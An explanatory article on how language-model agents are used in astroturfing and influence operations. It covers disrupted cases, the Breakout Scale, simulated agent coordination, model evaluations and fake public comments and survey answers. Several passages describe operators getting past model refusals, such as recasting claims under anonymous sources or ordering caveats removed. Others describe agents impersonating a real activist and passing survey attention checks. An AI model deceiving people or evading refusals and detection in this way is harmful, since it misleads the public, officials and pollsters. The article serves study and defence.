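# Language-model agents in propaganda and astroturfing: detection, access control and usage auditing

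## What astroturfing is and what language-model agents add to it

Astroturfing is the practice of making a directed campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. The word plays on "grassroots", since AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass. Companies, parties and governments did this long before software could generate text, by paying people to send letters or post comments and hiding who paid. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now let one person produce such comments in bulk and in many languages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan case in which one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts, with instructions to make them look like grassroots comment. Many of the posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices.

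Propaganda and influence operations both overlap with astroturfing. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines propaganda as a deliberate attempt to shape what people perceive and do in an actor's interest. Propaganda can be open about its source, as when a state radio station praises the government under its own name. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it, though its message may be true. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an operation, probably run from China, in which fictitious Americans complained that data centres push up household electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories. Some operations aim to rouse people who already agree rather than to persuade, and some aim only to distract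 people from an unwelcome story by filling their feeds with other material.

Anthropic defines an operation a little more broadly than most. It says an operation "typically" conceals its origin, and its 2026 cases include staff who used Claude to write for Sputnik and RT, Russian outlets whose ownership is public.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a term from platform rules. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy uses it only for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) describes it more plainly as groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about their identity and purpose. In one network, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, invented news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes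 of each other on 11 September 2025. Astroturfing can also happen without fake accounts. Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to promote a particular message. These influencers are real people posting as themselves, so Meta's wording does not obviously cover them.

A persona is an invented identity that an account or author keeps up over time. "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly has a doctorate from the University of Bergen, is the named author of 53 online articles, including pieces praising Russia on African news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found no credible evidence that he exists and traced his portrait to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

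An agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, with memory and the ability to act through software. Anthropic found one in an operation that it linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group in exile. The operators shared the agent, which had memory files containing banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. It kept producing material without a person directing each session. Many published cases involve less automation. In Kenya, the evidence suggests that a person typed requests and collected the results.

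A provider is a company that offers access to a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A platform is a service where people see content, such as X, Facebook or Telegram. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used, such as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report that described the campaign as already running. The user's other reports referred to locally run Chinese models.

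### Why apparent agreement carries weight

People infer what is true, and what is normal, partly from how many others seem to think so. This is reasonable as long as the others made up their own minds, but a reader can't tell whether they did by counting comments. If each person is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, one "yes" moves a reader with no initial view from even odds to 3 to 2 in favor of yes. Ten independent yeses move her to (3/2)^10, or about 58 to 1. If one person wrote all ten comments, the odds are still only 3 to 2. If somebody pays that person to write "yes" whatever the truth, the odds stay even, however many comments there are.

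Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) base much of their argument in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* on this assumption of independence. The "wisdom of crowds", in which pooled judgements outperform experts, depends on people judging separately. They also argue that citizens adjust their opinions more to what their peers appear to think than to evidence. They use "synthetic consensus" to mean the false impression, created by fake participants, that many independent people agree. Both comments and likes can add to this impression, because each appears to express another person's opinion.

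The paper makes a policy argument and does not report an experiment. It presents the harms as dependent on how platforms rank and moderate content, and cites a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter operation that detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

### Hired writers, scripted bots and agents

Faking a crowd requires labour to write and post, enough command of the audience's language to pass as local, and accounts to post from. With the older methods, at least one of these is in short supply.

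Hired writers can hold a conversation. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists and sent direct messages to people in both communities. But an operation that relies on hired writers can produce more only by hiring more people. OpenAI inferred from the user's reports that the programme that included the campaign against Takaichi employed at least hundreds of people and ran thousands of fake accounts. Foreign staff also make small mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues list those that have exposed such accounts: misused idioms, recurring grammatical errors, and backticks where a native writer would type apostrophes.

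Scripted bots, programs that post or share a prepared text, need hardly any labour once they are running and no language skill beyond what that text requires. They do need many accounts, because each one only repeats the message. In a 2022 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ben Nimmo, a long-time investigator of influence operations, describes a cluster of Twitter accounts that were most likely automated and all had cartoon cats as profile pictures. They spread a video from the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage under a headline that began "Humanitariandisaster". The accounts shared one another's posts, but nobody else did. Repetition also makes bots easier to detect. According to Goldstein and colleagues, investigators frequently discover campaigns through copied and pasted text.

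Agents reword the message every time and can reply to people, so a campaign avoids repeated text and much of the cost of paying staff. One person in rural Bangladesh used a simple custom program to request material in fixed batches, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali. In the People's Mojahedin operation, an agent imitated a real activist. It processed some 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts.

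Language models also lower the language barrier, without removing it. The Russian operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gave ChatGPT instructions in Russian, received comments mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic clue to their origin. Other operators worry instead about signs of machine writing. A news site in Ghana ran a generated article that was garbled because somebody had deleted the em-dashes.

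Accounts with an audience remain scarce. In one Russian case, the operator generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different names. The most-viewed post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 from an account with 827. Because all six posts came from the same model and prompt, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference in views. This is only one batch of posts, but the comparison is better controlled than most in this field.

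Automation may ease this shortage too. The operators of the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms, and they stressed in their work reports the need for credible accounts that would last. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of coordinated agents with lasting personas to win followers inside communities, though this is still largely a projection. The documented cases are mostly operations that a provider caught, so they may be a poor guide to more careful ones.

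### From operator to audience

Goldstein and colleagues identify four requirements for an operation: somebody must build a capable model, the propagandist must get access to it, the output must have a means of distribution, and an audience must take it in. A safeguard can act on any of the four. Following one of the Kenyan comments through these steps shows where something might have stopped it.

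An operator chose the comment's topic, talking points and hashtags before opening Claude. Anthropic does not know who the operator was or which organisation, if any, was behind the work. The same template was also used to advertise retail brands. Law can discourage people from commissioning or running such campaigns at this stage, but only if somebody can identify the operator.

The next checks came at the model. A provider can restrict who opens an account, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run usage audits, which systematically check records of model use for policy breaches. None of these is fully reliable. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators mentioned above got in through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator only after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat abuse of OpenAI's service. With an open-weight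 model on a private computer, the operator would have avoided these checks altogether.

Claude returned 50 posts, each cut to length. Anthropic cannot see an operation once its material is published. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider puts into generated text so that software can later recognise it, might have remained in the published text. Without one, a detector can examine only the wording.

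The text then needed an account to look like a citizen's opinion. Platforms can require evidence that each account belongs to a real person. One example is a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person. This check could limit the number of invented Kenyans, but it wouldn't stop real Kenyans from taking money to post.

Once on the platform, the comment joined others with the same message. A single post praising a minister is not suspicious, so the platform has to look for accounts that act together. Anthropic's investigators did find coordinated clusters around these posts. But the platform does not have the prompt, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that social media companies will struggle to know whether a campaign used a language model unless AI developers help them trace the text. Public reporting and access for outside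 researchers matter partly because the evidence is split between companies.

Labels, media literacy and published reports exposing a campaign can still help readers after all earlier defenses have failed. These measures were little needed in Kenya because, by Anthropic's assessment, the posts never spread beyond a circle of fake accounts and local influencers.

### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic rated the Kenyan operation "Category One" on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo proposed the scale in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use it in their public reports. It rates an operation by how many communities see its content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. "Platform" is broader here than usual and includes newspapers, broadcasters and the statements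 of celebrities.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan posts about electricity prices |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, and real users mostly ignored them |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Posts from the Russian network Rybar on X and Telegram |
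| Four | Mainstream media repeat the material uncritically | In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two Internet Research Agency posts in an article about Starbucks |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or poses a credible risk of doing so | Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation known as Indian Chronicles |

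Nimmo designed the scale for investigators who must decide quickly, on incomplete data, which operation to deal with first. It measures potential impact, because content has to be seen to work but may change nothing even when many people see it. He advises rating a long campaign moment by moment in his essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Spamouflage usually rated Two, but one of its videos reached Five when Venezuela's foreign minister shared it with his 1.7 million followers.

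A higher category does not mean a larger audience. OpenAI placed the Rybar network, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of Category Three. It gave a low Four to an operation in Argentina whose Facebook posts typically drew single-digit engagement, because regional news sites had carried some of its articles. Companies also seem to apply the categories differently. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. It found no sign of an audience beyond those accounts, so the operation looks more like a Two under Nimmo's wording.

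The scale fits worst when an operation does not seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes counting one-to-one exchanges between people and AI, and the slow integration of fake members into a community. For example, Anthropic rated the cloned activist operation Category Two because its material spread through the group's own media and amplifier accounts. The rating does not reflect the private conversations or the files that the operators compiled on dozens of people inside Iran.

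## How an agent-run campaign works

A language model by itself only returns text in response to requests. To run a campaign with one, an operator adds software that stores instructions and persona records, shows the model what other people are posting, and carries out its choices through accounts. Many operations also produce reports for whoever is paying. No published case covers all of these parts in detail, but each appears in at least one operation that providers have disrupted.

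### The instructions that fix the goal

A model has no record of earlier sessions unless software supplies one, so the operator of a long campaign has to restate the campaign's goal in each session. Anthropic found an elaborate example in an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, a transnational Islamist movement. It linked the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One person ran Claude on a private platform under the name "Deadshot" and used a master doctrine file to restate the mission, "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", in hundreds of sessions.

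The operator combined this file with current events and had Claude turn them into briefings, reports and speeches. The operation managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and used the copied identity of a real NGO to publish human-rights reports written for the state. Two people were to deliver ghost-written testimony at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, and neither speech mentioned the UAE. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on prominent journalists, and on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

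Anthropic lists testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" among its general trends, but in describing the case it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. It calls the copied NGO Swiss in one passage but says in another that the operator borrowed the identity of a Sudanese organisation. It also does not say how much of the work on the 300 accounts Claude did, so the figure is not a count of agents.

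Keeping everything in one standing file makes an operation easier to identify. This file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and nearly identical text in hundreds of sessions gives a provider a pattern to search for.

Instructions also fail when the model refuses them, but in two cases a person found a way around the refusal. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator asked Claude to name real people as militants to provoke security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The sellers of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one document as political defamation.

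### Personas and memory

A persona record holds an account's invented biography, political views and writing style, and often its earlier statements. The model reads the record before it writes, so that an account that claimed to be a nurse in March still claims to be one in June. Memory can also hold material that many personas share.

The People's Mojahedin operation used a shared agent platform named "Viktor", where each workspace had its own long-term memory files. One user loaded the group's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, although the users did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate. Shared memory like this replaces part of a manager's work, because people who have never met can use it to produce consistent material. At least four of the people involved worked for official media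 of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the group's political front.

The operation also collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of individuals. To make the agent imitate the activist whose Telegram account the operation had cloned, an operator told it in Persian that it was now that man. As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts sent one fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

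Shared memory spreads mistakes among agents as efficiently as it spreads doctrine. The network's first Instagram posts avoided naming the Mojahedin to look like neutral news. But the operation replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own variant, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", and an Iranian reader who knew the variant could have guessed the source. A copied identity is also weak because it fails as soon as a contact checks with the real person.

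### Choosing when to like, reply or post

Real users spend much of their time reacting to other people's posts, and they ignore most of what they see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that used Claude to choose such reactions for over 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post, in line with the client's political aims. It also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

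The service had clients in several countries and kept a separate set of narratives for each. These narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any government. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though this figure does not show how many of those people answered or changed their minds. No content went viral, but the operator sought long-term engagement that promoted moderate political positions rather than virality.

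Delegating these choices to a model exposes the operation to the model's provider. A hired writer can decide not to like a post without leaving a record. In this campaign such decisions went through Claude, so Anthropic was in a position to see them even when they led to no action on the platform. It is unclear from the published account whether the operator fed results back to the model, such as which comments drew replies. Without that information, the model's choices would not have improved over time.

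### Writing the text

To generate text, the operator gives the model a topic or a source article, a political angle and a format. LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind the network of invented news sites, standardised this step. It had Claude write original articles and rewrite real journalists' work, sometimes slanting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the material.

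Content written from a template tends to look alike, as with the network's near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda. The model can also add caveats that the operator doesn't want. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

The Bangladeshi operator also automated the stages after writing. Software converted the stories into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube a month ahead. This saved labour, but the videos could not reflect recent news or viewers' comments on the previous video.

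### Coordinating the accounts

Coordination requires some knowledge of what the other accounts are doing. Coordinated accounts share one another's posts, repeat the same hashtags and appear to agree independently. The UAE operation was centrally directed, and this was visible in its posts. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics linking the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to regional instability, all under one hashtag.

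In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues tested whether agents would coordinate without a human plan. They simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents were operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 leaned toward the campaign's position and half against it. In each of 50 rounds, an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from a random selection of others.

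The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds to review recent results and propose tactics. A separate agent then ranked the five best proposals.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group planning | Ordinary users |
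|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of operators' comments that went to other operators | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |
| Similarity in meaning between posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

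The goal alone produced most of the clustering. If an operator had picked accounts at random, about 18% of its re-shares would have gone to fellow operators, who were nine of the 49 other accounts. If it had picked at random from accounts on its own political side, about 31% would have. The actual figure was 82%, though that may be because the operators posted more about their candidate than other accounts did.

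Orlando and colleagues emphasise a different result, that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as planning with them. One agent explained a re-share by saying that the post "strongly supports my teammate's message". The evidence for this result is weaker than it looks, because some of the rise from 0.82 to 0.96 may come from instructions to coordinate. According to the main text, the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination".

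According to the appendix, a random draw determined which actions agents took, while the model wrote the content. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what the agents wrote and whom they supported than about when they acted. With only ten operators, the network could not become much denser once most of them were interacting.

Coordination increased re-shares from ordinary users, which were also Llama agents, but comments stayed at about 0.33 per post and the audience became no more diverse. Because no people were involved, the gain in re-shares is weak evidence of how people would respond.

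When the operators planned together, they proposed boosting posts that were already doing well, keeping to shared themes and phrases, answering receptive outsiders and promoting one another. Human campaigns already use these tactics. The experiment shows that a model available to anybody can derive them from a goal and some performance figures.

### Reporting to the client

The operator of a paid campaign has to show the client that the money is having an effect. The platform aimed at Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, included dashboards that its developers had built with Claude. The dashboards tracked the likes and views that about a thousand fake X accounts generated for each target. They recorded figures in the millions for one senior government official, but Anthropic could not verify these because they came from the operator's own tools. The client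 could also choose a result in advance, and one request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

Such a report combines the fake accounts' activity with real people's responses. The seller has little reason to separate them, since the combined number is larger. An agent that used these figures to decide what to post next would make the problem worse, because it would favour whatever its own accounts had inflated.

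Work reports can also expose an operation. In the Chinese campaign about data centres, the operators used ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they also used it to write and polish work reports that revealed their security concerns. Operators who hide their identity from the public still have to describe their work honestly enough for a superior to recognise it, and when they use a model to write that description, its provider may see it.

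### What would count as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memory. They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and human responses. They need minimal human oversight, and they can operate on several platforms. The operations that Anthropic disrupted have some of these properties, but none clearly has all five.

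| Property | Closest published case | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | "Viktor" kept long-term memory files and imitated an activist in live conversation | Hardly at all |
| Coordination with varied tone and content | The French network rewrote stories for different audiences | Its sites published almost identical articles within minutes |
| Real-time adaptation | The 2025 service chose reactions to individual posts | No published evidence that it learned from the results |
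| Minimal human oversight | The Bangladeshi pipeline wrote stories and queued videos with little supervision | It followed a fixed schedule |
| Several platforms | The Mojahedin network used Instagram, Telegram and X | Hardly at all |

The agents' posts in the experiment by Orlando and colleagues were also far more alike than those of ordinary users, partly because the experiment used ten copies of one model to promote one candidate under one hashtag.

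Schroeder and colleagues also list five advances that they think matter for influence operations:

- Coordination can move away from central command. Agents adapt locally and synchronise from time to time with a central node.
- Agents can use software that maps social networks to find receptive communities, then win followers there with tailored appeals.
- They can imitate people closely enough, with realistic portraits, local slang and irregular posting times, to evade detectors designed for copied text.
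- They may improve themselves by testing many versions of a message and spreading those that work.
- They can stay active around the clock for long periods, and so gradually change a community's language and norms.

Several trends relevant to agent-run campaigns are documented rather than projected. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, which suggests that it is mainly aimed at the software that gathers training data for language models.

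The paper mostly describes the five advances as things agents could do. A single adversary "could" operate thousands of personas, and swarms "may" run millions of small tests. The paper describes no deployed swarm that combines all five. In one of Anthropic's later cases, that of the cloned activist, an agent with lasting memory talked to members of a real community. None of those cases offers a comparable example of self-improvement through mass testing, the advance that would depend most on good data about how real people respond.

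### What agents run and what people still do

In the published operations, agents do much of the writing, translation and record-keeping, and in a few cases they choose how to react or hold conversations. People choose the goal and the targets, set up the software, pay for the accounts and deal with the client. Anthropic called its 2025 case "semi-autonomous", and that description fits most of the cases companies have published since.

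The "Viktor" network's agent could run unattended, but the network still had a committee that approved material and a review process that ran from content correctors to managers. In their messages, members used the phrase "per our contract" and repeatedly mentioned the group's leadership. Anthropic thought the work was probably assigned centrally but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

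In the Central African Republic, Claude helped a Russian-speaking operator manage human workers. The operator supplied daily content to a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The operator also had Claude write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", then asked it which employees to keep or dismiss, based on scores for their articles. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, higher than the more automated ones in Bangladesh and Iran, because a real station broadcast the material every day.

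These are only the operations that providers caught, so automation may have gone further than they show. Tests of what models can do are therefore a useful second source.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a test in which a model runs a campaign on artificial social media platforms for several simulated weeks. The environment bans accounts and limits how often they can post, and the operator may change the objective halfway through. One scenario calls for reducing turnout for a candidate, and another for inflaming divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, and ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. At the highest level, Opus 5 had median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the two scenarios, compared with 21 and 24 for the older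 Opus 4.8.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need "substantial human direction" for many steps of a real campaign. The versions with full safety training refused the tasks altogether.

The result had changed by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with the higher of the company's two thresholds for harmful manipulation. The lower threshold requires a model to automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. The higher one requires it to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. The model must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

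Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. Scores were too high for the test to measure further improvement, and the people the model was supposed to manipulate were simulated. The test suggests that a model without safety training can handle most of the operational work, including recovering from bans. It does not show whether such a model could keep a real person's trust for months, which is the part of the threshold that a simulation is least able to check.

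## Fabricated input to public consultations, legislators and polls

Officials and pollsters read what they receive because that is their job, and they tend to treat it as a count or sample of public opinion. An operator can therefore reach them without winning followers or keeping a stranger's trust for months. US federal agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021), so even an unknown sender gets a hearing.

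Public comment sites and online surveys do little to check who is responding. Max Weiss, who tested a federal comment site in 2019, told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that most such sites "really just have a text box" and a submit button. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* reports that most research platforms ask for very little proof that a participant is human.

Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement relies on a little friction, because the effort someone makes to comment shows how much the issue matters to them. If software removes that effort, a mayor can no longer learn much from a thousand letters.

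### The net neutrality comments

Public consultations attracted fraud on a huge scale before language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, repealed the "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster speeds. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the New York Attorney General's office found nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the repeal were fake.

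Broadband for America, an industry group, paid for more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. It spent $4.2 million, according to The Republic's *NY AG*, or about 50 cents a comment. Marketing firms known as lead generators did the work. Attorney General Letitia James said in a statement quoted by WBFO (2021) that such firms lured people to websites with free offers, then took their identities and fabricated their responses. Her office found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud or directly took part in it, as Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes.

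One 19-year-old college student accounted for another 7.7 million fake comments, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* The remaining fakes, under two million, came from unknown sources. Fake comments supported both sides of the issue.

Most of the fraud was crude. Weiss recalled that 96% of the comments belonged to campaigns that repeated the same text, which made the fraud easy to suspect. Even so, the Attorney General published her findings more than three years after the repeal. They show how much fraud there was but not whether it affected the decision, since the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, favoured repeal anyway.

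### The 2019 Medicaid test

Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate and by his own account a novice programmer, wanted to know what would happen if fabricated comments did not repeat one another. Idaho had asked for federal approval to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, and the public could comment on a federal website. Weiss used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write comments and a second program to submit them. He reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that he submitted 1,001 comments, stopped when they made up more than half of the total, and then formally withdrew them.

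The final count was 1,810 comments, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020), so 55% were Weiss's. The site began to block one of the internet addresses he was using, but submissions from the others continued undetected. Some of his comments complained of red tape or called the change immoral, and some described the experiences of invented families. When Weiss showed people a selection, at least one generated comment convinced every respondent that a human had written it.

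The site accepted the comments Weiss generated with GPT-2, a model far weaker than any chatbot now on sale. Because Weiss withdrew the comments, the test can't show whether officials would have noticed them or given them any weight.

### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested US state legislators by sending more than 7,000 of them letters about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half of the letters and GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, wrote the other half, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. The researchers had trained the model on human-written letters and had it argue from both the left and the right. They randomly assigned the letters to legislators. The New Republic gives the total as 32,000 emails,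 while the researchers' own article, *How AI Threatens Democracy*, reposted by nhac.vn, gives it as about 35,000.

Kreps and Kriner measured whether the office replied. They reasoned, in an article for Brookings, that a busy legislator would ignore an obviously robotic message and prefer to answer real constituents. Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*.

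That headline is slightly too strong. With some 16,000 letters on each side, chance would rarely produce a gap of 1.9 points, even allowing for each office having received four or five letters. The gap also varied by issue. Reply rates were nearly identical on guns and health care, and on education they were slightly higher for machine-written letters, though not significantly. If each issue had about the same number of letters, the gap on the other three must have averaged nearly four points. So some machine-written letters probably struck staff as odd, but far too few for an office to filter them out by judging which letters deserve a reply.

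A reply also shows only that somebody in the office found the letter worth answering, not that the legislator counted it as a constituent's view or voted differently. More than four in five letters of either kind got no answer.

### The Southern California air rules

The best-known recent case began at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. It rejected the rules 7 to 5.

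The comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that has advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, hired it. California Strategies' clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which has publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation from February 2026. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had used its database to contact over half a million people in the region.

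The district's staff were worried to find that multiple messages came from one CiviClick email address under different people's names, and that one message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule the district had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about one.

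Three out of five is very weak evidence about 20,000 comments. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the true share of unauthorised letters could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who are surprised to hear about "their" letter may be more likely to write back. The district called the result inconclusive.

The role of AI is even less certain. Clevinger confirmed that his company offers AI tools for personalising messages but denied using them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The reprint's headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI.

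Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board was under other pressures too. A federal prosecutor had warned it that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. One switched vote would have turned the 7–5 result into a tie, so the emails may have mattered, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressures.

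Similar complaints came from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were referring to. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed group used a platform called Speak4 to email air regulators, and at least 10 of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The lawmakers requested the investigation in March 2026, but no formal investigation of the Southern California campaign had begun when Takemura wrote that month. The board had sent the rules back to a committee, with no date to reconsider them.

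### Synthetic survey respondents

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, set out to show that the screens pollsters have long used against careless and dishonest respondents no longer work. His paper, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), describes an agent that takes surveys. One layer of software reads the page and enters the answers, simulating mouse movements, reading pauses and typing errors. The other layer is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, which picks each answer to fit an invented person and that person's earlier answers.

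Westwood gave a language-model agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, with a new persona every time. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that few people could do, such as writing code in an old programming language.

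It followed political instructions just as readily. When told to favour one party, it still reported its persona's own party affiliation but changed nearly all its other answers. The Republican share on a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38.3% to 97.3% or fell to 1%, depending on which party it was told to favour.

Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 such answers would have reversed the lead, depending on the poll. If one candidate leads by a share *m* in a poll of *n* people, reversing the lead takes more than *m* × *n* fake answers for the other side, so a one-point lead among 1,599 people disappears with 16 and reverses with 17. Close polls are always this fragile, with or without AI, but the difficulty of getting even 17 coordinated liars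 into the sample used to protect them.

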